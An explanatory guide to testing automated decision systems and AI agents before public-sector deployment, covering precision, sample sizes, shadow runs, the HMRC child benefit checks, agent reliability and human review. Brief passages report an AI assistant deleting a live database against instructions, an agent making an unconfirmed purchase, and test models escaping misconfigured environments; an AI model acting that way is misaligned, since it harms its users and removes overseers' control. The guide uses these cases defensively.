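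Testers then compare the outputs with the correct answers and split the results by type of case and by group of people. Suppose a system makes 60 errors in 2,000 cases, an error rate of 3%. If 40 of those errors affect the 100 people with irregular earnings, the system is wrong about 40% of them and only about 1% of everyone else. The split also helps locate the fault, because 40 similar errors probably share a cause.

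It helps to describe each kind of error by what happens to the person, because the technical terms can mislead. When a college's early warning system overlooks a struggling student, McConvey and colleagues call the error a false positive, because "positive" in their model means success. In fraud detection, "positive" usually means fraud, so a buyer should check which outcome a supplier calls "positive" before reading its results.

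### From error rates to precision

Two rates describe how well a system separates the cases it should flag from those it should not. Sensitivity is the share of the first group that it flags, and specificity is the share of the second group that it leaves unflagged. If the institution also knows the base rate, the share of all cases that should be flagged, it can calculate precision, which is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly.

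For example, a benefits office might have one million cases, 1% of them fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent cases, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 5% of the honest cases, so its specificity is 95%.

- Fraudulent cases: 1,000,000 × 1% = 10,000
- Correct flags: 10,000 × 90% = 9,000
- Honest cases: 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000
- Wrong flags: 990,000 × 5% = 49,500
- Precision: 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 49,500) = about 15%

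The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is:

precision = (*b* × sensitivity) ÷ (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity))

The system handles about 95% of all cases correctly, yet about 85% of the people it flags are honest. This happens because there are 99 honest cases for every fraudulent one, so wrongly flagging a small share of honest people produces more flags than correctly flagging most fraudsters.

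Precision changes with the base rate even if the software stays the same. It would be about 67% if 10% of cases were fraudulent, and about 95% in a test set that was half fraud. Developers often build such balanced sets because they need enough examples of fraud to train the system, but precision measured on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in ordinary work. A buyer should calculate precision from the sensitivity, the specificity and its own base rate, then check the result on its own cases, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ from place to place.

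### Moving the threshold

Many systems produce a score, and the institution chooses the threshold above which it flags a case. Raising the threshold reduces the number of honest people flagged but lets more fraud through. The table continues the example with invented figures.

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest cases flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Fraud missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
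| Low | 97% | 12% | 9,700 | 118,800 | 300 | 8% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 1% | 6,000 | 9,900 | 4,000 | 38% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 990 | 7,000 | 75% |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, and the right one depends on what happens after a case is flagged. If a caseworker checks the file before anything happens to the claimant, a precision of 15% may be acceptable, although at two hours a file, checking the cases flagged at the medium threshold would take 117,000 hours. If the flag stops someone's payments, even a precision of 75% means that one in four of the people flagged loses money wrongly. The official responsible for the decisions should choose the threshold and sign for it, because an institution that simply keeps the supplier's default accepts a balance of errors that nobody there has considered.

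Testers should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the errors on another, because the threshold may fit the first set well partly by chance.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model that a system can have a good general score without producing useful alerts. In a 2021 external validation, independent researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, well below the supplier's claim. In this kind of study, researchers take patients whose data were not used to develop the model, establish which of them had sepsis and compare this with the model's scores.

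The alerts performed worse than the AUC might suggest. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the first version had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12% at the standard alert thresholds. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would identify 33, miss 67 and raise false alarms for roughly 240 patients without it, which would soon give staff reason to ignore the alerts.

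Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital relying on one published study could therefore have found support for either buying or rejecting the model.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a different statistical method and trains on local data, whereas the first applied the same fixed weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These are much better than the 2021 result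 of 0.63, so a buyer today should not judge the product by that earlier figure. But the study also found low precision, a heavy alert burden and large differences between institutions, and it recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

A system can have a high AUC and low precision because the AUC does not depend on the base rate. It measures how often the system scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, regardless of how many more patients in the hospital do not have sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the condition, therefore recommends measuring sensitivity and precision at the threshold that clinicians will use.

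Testers also have to decide what counts as sepsis, since doctors and researchers use several definitions. The second version was trained using one of them, Sepsis-3. A hospital that uses a different definition could record errors that only reflect the difference between the two. Testers must also decide how to count repeated alerts, because the model keeps rescoring each patient. If they use only each patient's highest score, they may credit the model with an alert that came after doctors had started treatment.

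### How many cases to test

A system that makes errors can still pass a test without any. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* random cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a higher error rate, it would be even lower. Statisticians summarise this in the rule of three, which states that after *n* random cases without an error, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

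An error rate of 1% may still be too high, since it would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in an institution with a million cases. Testers need about 3,000 cases without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%. The bound rises with every error they find. One error in 300 cases puts it at about 1.6%, and two put it at about 2.1%.

The same calculation applies to each group. If a sample of 300 includes 15 people with a disability and the system handles all 15 correctly, its error rate for disabled people could still be as high as 18%. To get a reliable figure for a small group, testers have to draw extra cases from it at random. The calculation does not work for hand-picked cases, because they do not represent any larger population.

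When an outcome is rare, a random sample contains few cases of it. In the benefits example, 300 random cases would include about three frauds, far too few to measure sensitivity. Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately is more efficient. With 300 random flagged cases, testers could estimate a precision of 15% to within about four percentage points. They would need a much larger sample of unflagged cases, since only about one in 1,000 would be fraudulent. Testers can add frauds that investigators have already proved, but the old methods found those, so a system may catch them easily and still miss other kinds.

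### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the system receives live cases through the connections it will use after launch. Staff decide the cases as usual without seeing the system's outputs, which go into a log. The run should last long enough to include the busy and unusual times of the year, such as the start of a school term or the date when benefit rates change.

Live cases expose problems that a tidy set of past files hides. For example, another department's data may arrive two days late, or a new version of a form may leave a field blank. Testers should examine every case where the system and the staff disagree, and establish which was right. They should also check a random sample of the cases where both agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Finally, they should read the letters that the system would have sent, and ask a few people from outside the institution to try answering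 them.

In a pilot, unlike in a shadow run, the system's outputs take effect on a small number of people. A pilot can show how people respond, but it harms those the system wrongly flags.

### Child benefit and travel data

In 2024 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), piloted a process with encouraging results, but the next year it launched a different one. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family has emigrated. To find such families, it used passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

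For the pilot, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office found 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a death or a government posting overseas. Experienced staff then looked up the others in the payroll tax records and dropped 527 who seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It classed 2,245 of them, or 61%, as ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks.

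The pilot benefited from a random sample and from evidence of residence that came from outside the travel data. But the 1,411 entitled families lost their payments until they proved they were eligible. HMRC also stopped the benefit of anyone who did not reply, so some families counted as ineligible may have been eligible but missed a letter. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. The 61% figure appears to take account of these reversals. Because nobody examined the roughly 196,000 claimants without a match, the pilot could not show how many emigrants the travel data had missed.

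HMRC expected the entitled families affected by its checks to make up less than 1% of all recipients. As expected, the pilot suspended payments to only 1,411 entitled families, about 0.7% of the claimants who were not found ineligible. But those families were 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended. An official who saw only the 0.7% figure would have thought the selection almost perfect.

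Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and again suspended payments immediately. It had moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available and it considered the check too complicated for temporary workers. The Home Office data now covered five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and did not notice it until after the launch, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. For travel to most European countries, HMRC had also replaced its letter to claimants with an untested 14-page version containing 73 questions.

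Many of the resulting errors were predictable. The travel data recorded bookings as well as departures, so they included people who had never left. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who did not board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the gate. The data covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed to have stayed abroad. HMRC also questioned claims for children born after the supposed absence. A few test cases written by someone who knew about these gaps would have caught all three faults.

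In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that by the end of December 17,048 claimants had turned out to be entitled and 1,109 ineligible (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). Another 5,637 enquiries were still open, according to an MP's question to the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*. Among the decided cases, the precision was 1,109 ÷ 18,157, or about 6%. If every open case had proved ineligible, it would have risen to 6,746 ÷ 23,794, or about 28%.

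Marks told the MPs that the final figure was likely to be between 30% and 50%, which was impossible on his own numbers. The count was wrong because HMRC had included cases that it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises HMRC's March letter correcting the figures. Marks (2026) sent the committee a further update in September.

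| Date of results | Entitled | Ineligible | Still open | Precision on decided cases | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 | 6% | 28% |
| End of December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% | 46% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% | 39% |

Even the corrected December figures would have misled anyone who looked only at decided cases. Entitled families had good reason to reply quickly, whereas HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. The final precision of about 39% was nearly five times the December rate, but it was within the range that was still possible given the open cases. A report on a test with unfinished cases should therefore give the lowest and highest possible results.

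HMRC could have used this arithmetic during the rollout. In mid-November 2025 it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to an internal report that The Detail obtained. The National Audit Office's figures imply that HMRC had by then cleared roughly 10,800 of the 23,794 families, so at most about 55% could still be ineligible.

Moving the payroll check seems to account for about half of the fall in precision, the share of enquiries that found an ineligible claimant. Precision was 61% in the pilot and 38% on the National Audit Office's April 2026 figures. When HMRC belatedly ran a simplified version of the check on the suspended claimants, it reinstated 5,327 payments, 22% of the total. Without those people, precision would have been about 49%. HMRC attributes the drop mainly to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the National Audit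 Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some families whom HMRC cleared may therefore have been ineligible, and the true precision may be somewhat higher than 39%.

A shadow run would have revealed the payroll problem with little effort. Experienced staff could have looked up 300 of the new matches in the payroll records without writing to anyone. At the rate HMRC later found, about 66 of the 300 would have had a UK job.

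Splitting the results by region could have exposed another fault. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were entitled, a precision of only 10%. Many people there fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, which leaves no record of their return. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably examined only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few for the problem to show. But 140 cases can reveal a difference this large. At a precision of 10%, HMRC would have found about 14 ineligible people among them, compared with about 85 at the national rate. The payroll check may have hidden part of the difference during the pilot, and Athow's number was an estimate, so the split might still have missed the problem, but it would have taken almost no effort.

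HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It moved the payroll check back to the beginning, added rail and ferry records, and now gives people a month to reply before it suspends anything. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, and he compares this favourably with the earlier 39%. The comparison is premature because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, and the open ones could still take the final figure anywhere from about 8% to 92%.

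### What these tests miss

Test results reflect the people and rules of the period the cases came from. After a recession, a new law or a change in who applies, the system may receive kinds of cases that hardly appeared in the sample. A decision inside the project can also change the population, as it did when HMRC's data began to cover five years of travel. Before launch, staff should compare the mix of cases in the shadow run with that in the earlier test, and test again if they differ much.

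People also change their behaviour when outputs start to have consequences. Applicants learn which answers help them, and caseworkers may check a file less carefully once the software has cleared it. If doctors treat a patient promptly after an alert, the patient may never develop the predicted condition, so a successful warning can look like an error. A shadow run shows none of these effects because its outputs reach nobody. It also doesn't show how hard it will be for a wrongly flagged person to correct the mistake. HMRC asked some families for bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and medical records, and many who were entitled had trouble providing them.

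Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Experienced caseworkers can agree on a reading of the law that a court would reject. Australian officials, for example, had averaged incomes for decades before Robodebt. A lawyer or former tribunal member from outside the department should review some of the agreed answers, including those that nobody disputed. Outcomes that the institution itself decides need similar care. HMRC's count of ineligible families fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July as people successfully challenged its decisions, but families who never challenged a mistake remain in the count.

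### Results that should halt deployment

The institution should fix its numerical limits before anyone sees the results, and sign them off at the level that will approve the launch. It should not deploy the system if any of these is true:

- The experts disagree so often that the institution cannot say what a right answer is.
- The highest error rate consistent with the test exceeds the limit, even if the measured rate does not.
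- The error rate for one group or type of case exceeds the limit, or the sample contains too few of those cases to tell.
- At the institution's real base rate, the system would flag more people than staff can check before anyone loses money or a service.
- Rule-based software gives an unlawful result in even one test case. The supplier has to repair the rule, and testers then run the whole set again.
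- The system makes at least as many harmful errors as the present process or a simple rule, and offers no other benefit that would justify them.
- The shadow run gives clearly worse results than the test on past cases, and nobody can explain why.
- So many cases remain undecided that the final result could fall on either side of the limit.
- The software version, data, preliminary checks or staffing planned for the launch differ from those in the test.

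## Assessing general-purpose models and AI agents

Testers can check a benefits calculator by comparing the amount it produces with the correct one. A general-purpose model is harder to check because it can answer one question in countless wordings, some of them correct but misleading, and may answer differently when asked again. Its supplier can also change or withdraw it after the institution has tested it. If the model runs an AI agent, it can cancel a booking or send a letter by mistake before anyone checks its output. The institution still needs the test on past cases and the shadow run, but it has to adapt both.

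### What general scores leave out

Suppliers often advertise a model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that could tell a public body whether an agent suits its work. Their criteria were that a benchmark should follow a whole process, use realistic tasks and data, cover work that public bodies do, and report what the agent costs to run and how well it serves different groups. They used a language model to classify more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all the criteria. Only eight covered a whole process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration and logistics. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 2% reported fairness.

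These counts are approximate. Of the papers that the researchers also classified themselves, the language model marked 15% as relevant to the public sector and the researchers marked 24%, so the model may have missed some. But a missed benchmark would change the result only if it also reported both cost and fairness, and the survey found only one paper on any subject that did.

Benchmarks contain mistakes too. The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service, including an airline's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Agents scored much better without those tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, were broken.

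Even a sound benchmark can mislead a buyer who needs high reliability. On the original set of tasks used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task had to be one that takes a skilled person no more than 27 minutes. Newer models manage longer tasks, but a buyer still has to ask which success rate a supplier's figure assumes, because few institutions could accept even 80% if nobody checks the results.

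### Running the same case several times

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks.

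They scored consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 60% of their attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds at 60 tasks and always fails at the other 40, so its consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. An institution could use agent A if staff learned to recognise the 40 tasks and did them themselves. This would not work with agent B, which could fail at any task, even one it had done correctly before.

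Suppliers can report an agent's results over repeated attempts as the chance that at least one attempt succeeds or the chance that all of them do. If an agent has an 80% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but in all five only 33% of the time. An institution that runs the agent once per case should ignore the 99.97%, because that figure is useful only to someone who can make several attempts and tell which one succeeded.

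Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so paying for a more capable model may not make results more consistent. Most models handled broken tools well, but many performed worse when the researchers reworded a request. This matters for a public service because applicants describe the same problem in different words.

Some institutions plan to let the system handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to staff. This works only if the system tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every case and is right in 80% of them is accurate about its average performance, but staff cannot use its confidence to tell which cases to check. Recent models estimate their average performance better than older ones did, but on the assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes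 from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

The study covers only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, and it leaves out deliberate attacks. A housing office cannot use its results to predict how well an agent will process housing applications, but the office can copy the method, which requires little more than running the agent several times on each of the office's own cases.

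### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming errors are independent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

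An agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to complete 90% of its 20-step tasks without an error. If checks between steps catch and correct four in five errors, an agent that gets 95% of steps right leaves an error uncorrected in only 1% of steps, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they all occur in the same difficult cases, an agent that is 95% reliable at each step could complete almost 95% of its tasks. But one early mistake, such as opening the wrong person's file, can spoil every later step. Testers should use the table to judge whether a plan is realistic, then measure how often the agent completes whole tasks.

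### Building the test from the institution's own work

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave unlawful advice about tips, which Rystrøm and colleagues attribute to insufficient testing on the subject. The city's staff presumably knew which questions business owners ask most often, and an employment lawyer could have checked the chatbot's answers to 100 of them in a few days.

A test set should use real enquiries in their original wording, including spelling mistakes, missing details and every language the institution receives. It should also include questions that the system should decline or pass to a person. For an agent, each test should run from the incoming document to the final letter or payment. In their benchmark study, Rystrøm and colleagues write that research on earlier failures, including Michigan's MIDAS, often found that institutions had focused on the decision and neglected the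 steps before and after it.

Acceptable answers can differ in wording, so experts write a marking scheme before they see any answers. For each enquiry, the scheme lists what the answer must and must not contain and when the system should refer the person to staff. For example, an answer about tips would fail if it told an employer to keep a share of them, however well it explained everything else. For an agent, testers also check the records it changed and the steps it took, since it may reach the right result after opening files it had no reason to open.

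Testers need to establish what the system did from a log of the documents it read and the actions it took. They should not rely on the system's own explanation, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Every case needs several runs. If an agent makes a certain harmful error in 10% of its attempts at a case, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 59% chance. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. That many runs would be impractical for every case, but it is reasonable for a few in which an error would make someone lose their home or income. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious, and recommends setting minimum results before the first run. The paper also keeps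 the measures separate, because a combined score could hide a dangerous weakness behind several good results.

Running 60 cases five times each shows how consistent the system is on those 60 cases. The institution still needs enough different cases to estimate the system's overall error rate, and 300 results from repeated runs are not equivalent to results from 300 different cases. The log should also record the cost of each run. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent could use very different amounts of computing power on the same task, so a budget based on one trial is unreliable.

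### Checking the graders

Marking thousands of written answers by hand is slow, so testers often have another language model do it. That model also needs to be tested. Experts independently mark a random sample of the answers, and testers compare the model's grades with the experts' grades.

Overall agreement with experts can be a misleading measure of an automated grader. Suppose experts find 20 unacceptable answers among 200. The grader rejects 10 of these and 4 acceptable ones. It agrees with the experts on 186 answers, or 93%, yet it misses half of the unacceptable ones. The institution should limit the share of unacceptable answers that the grader may pass, and have people mark every answer in the most serious categories.

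A grader can also be good at judging one thing and poor at another. Rystrøm and colleagues compared their classifying model's labels with their own, using a measure of agreement on which 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The model scored 100% on whether a paper reported costs, which is fairly easy to see, but only 29% on whether a benchmark followed a whole process, where two people reached 63%. An institution should therefore check its grader separately on each question in the marking scheme, because a grader that reliably notices a missing deadline may still be poor at recognising misleading advice.

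### Permissions and confirmation

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. One that helps with housing applications might be allowed to read the current applicant's file and draft a letter, but it would not need to open other files, delete anything or send the letter. Each permission should expire when the task is finished.

The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a written instruction to the model is not enough. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. It could not have done so if its account had lacked permission to delete the database. In another case that Rabanser and colleagues mention, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both companies had judged their agents capable in internal assessments.

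Acts that the institution cannot undo, such as paying money, deleting records or sending a refusal, should wait until a person confirms them. The payment system or the mail system should require the confirmation, so that the agent has no way to skip it. The person needs to see exactly what will happen, for example "pay £1,240 to this account", and not a summary that the agent has written. (People also approve bad requests, so confirmation reduces the risk without removing it.)

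Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the airline tasks, across all the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. But rare disasters barely change an average, so the researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score and treated it as a separate limit that an agent must meet. An institution can also treat safety separately by calculating each payment with ordinary rule-based software and using the agent only to collect the facts.

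Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without human approval, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for staff. They say AI coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because programmers review the code before it takes effect. This wide use suggests that an institution new to agents should begin with drafts that an expert can check faster than write. The institution should also compare the time taken and the errors made with those of its present process, because wide use does not prove that coding assistants save time or produce better software.

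### Checking the test environment

An institution has to test an agent on copies of its systems, where mistakes affect nobody. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had reached real companies. The test environments were misconfigured, and an outside partner helped with the testing.

If leading AI companies can get this wrong, an institution should not accept a contractor's assurance that the test environment is sealed off. Before the first run, a security specialist who works for neither the supplier nor the contractor should confirm that the agent cannot reach the internet, live records or anyone else's systems. The specialist should also check that the environment contains no working passwords or payment details, and that the institution's staff can shut it down. The specialist should repeat these checks whenever someone changes the environment, because a single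 new connection can make the earlier results invalid.

### When the supplier changes the model

Test results apply to one version of a model, and versions do not last long. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would withdraw three widely used models and several related ones from its API, the connection through which other software uses them. From 11 December 2026, any program that requests one of these models gets an error, and versions that customers have trained further on their own data also stop working.

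An error message at least alerts the institution. *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (TecAdmin, 2026) reports that Google chose instead to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones automatically from 1 December 2026. The institution's software keeps running, but the answers may change, and an office that had not read the announcement could go on citing test results for a model it no longer used.

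The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. TecAdmin's mid-November list gave GPT-6.1 Sol as a successor to GPT-5, but by early December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol. An institution that had promptly tested GPT-6.1 Sol would have had to decide whether to repeat its tests on the newer model.

Replacing a model can also change the price. Suppose an office uses GPT-5 mini to sort a million enquiries, each with 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 500 of output. At the prices TecAdmin gives, this would cost $1,500, while the same number of tokens would cost $4,500 with the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra. Both sums are small compared with staff wages, and retesting the system properly would probably cost more than the price increase.

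The institution should repeat its whole test before any new model goes into use, and whenever someone changes the instructions, tools or documents the model uses. The new version may be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that staff do not expect. Suppose the old model handled 450 of 500 cases correctly and the new one handles 460. The new model may have corrected 35 old errors and introduced 25 new ones. Staff who had learned where the old model went wrong would not know to check for the new errors, so testers should read all 25.

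### Cursor and OpenAI

An institution can also lose access to a model because of a dispute between other companies. Many programmers use Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, which offers models from several suppliers. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, as its contract allowed after a change of ownership. It proposed 12 November as the final day. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but get no new ones. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Musk companies had broken their contracts.

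The 76 days between the announcement and the proposed date were the longest notice allowed by the contract, to which Cursor's customers were not a party. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Most customers would therefore have noticed little, but an organisation that had tested and approved only an OpenAI model would have had to repeat its assessment.

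OpenAI advised users to connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts and pay for the models directly. This would have restored only some functions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists autocomplete, automations and background agents among the functions that would not have worked. An institution that planned to rely on a workaround would have needed to test it too.

OpenAI did not cut off access in the end. On 12 November it postponed the deadline without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, its most capable model. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their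 outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

For three months, customers could not know whether they needed to switch. Those who switched in September paid for a change that proved unnecessary, but waiting could have meant losing the model in the middle of their work. An institution can avoid this choice by testing a second model from another supplier before launch and repeating the test periodically. It can also run an openly available model on its own computers. No supplier can withdraw that model, but the institution has to maintain and secure it. For work that cannot stop, staff should still be able to do it without any model.

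### Results that rule out a launch

The results that should halt any automated system apply here too. In addition, an institution should not put a general-purpose model or an agent into service if any of these is true:

- The evidence consists only of benchmark scores.
- Repeated runs of the same case, or reworded versions of it, give different results more often than the limit allows.
- The system completes too few whole tasks correctly, even if its individual steps look reliable.
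- The automated grader passes more unacceptable answers than the limit allows, and people cannot mark enough of them instead.
- In any run, the agent did something seriously harmful that its permissions and the confirmation step would not have stopped in real use.
- The agent can pay, delete or send something irreversible without a confirmation that it has no way to skip.
- Nobody independent has verified the test environment. In that case the test itself should not begin.
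- The supplier can replace the model before the institution has retested the system.
- The institution has no tested way to continue the work if the model disappears.

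## Designing human review that catches errors

Human review of an automated system protects people only if reviewers notice the wrong outputs and accept the correct ones, and they often fail at one or both. Yet many institutions believe they control a system as long as a person checks its outputs. The promise of such a check can even get a system approved after tests have shown that it makes too many mistakes.

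### What oversight policies ask of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk-scoring tools. Twenty, like Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An institution can get round such a rule by having an employee approve every output. Fourteen stress that staff may use their own judgement. For example, the developer of the risk-scoring tool COMPAS wrote that staff should override its score where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to reject an output, understand how the system works and weigh all other relevant information.

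Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. People who are free to reject an output often reject the wrong ones. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations did not solve the problem, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces over-reliance but does not remove it, so the EU AI Act's requirement that reviewers know about the danger is probably not enough.

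Green also objects that a reviewer gives managers someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the system's suppliers had more influence over that error rate than the detective did.

An evaluation of Allegheny County's child-protection tool found that staff overrode many of its errors. They had details of the reported concern as well as the score, which may have helped. Green still concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard and should make agencies publicly justify each algorithm before adopting it.

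### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong output despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A review screen that lets reviewers approve an output with one click but requires a written reason to reject it creates the same obstacle to correction.

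Experts make these errors too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

But the strength of automation bias seems to depend heavily on who is reviewing and why. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers try to finish many tasks quickly, and asked them questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three other studies also used experts and realistic tasks, and found much weaker evidence of bias.

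This is evidence against Green's broadest claim, that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, but it does not show that a tired caseworker with a long queue will do as well as an expert who has volunteered for a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. An institution therefore has to measure its own reviewers' success rate rather than take it from the literature.

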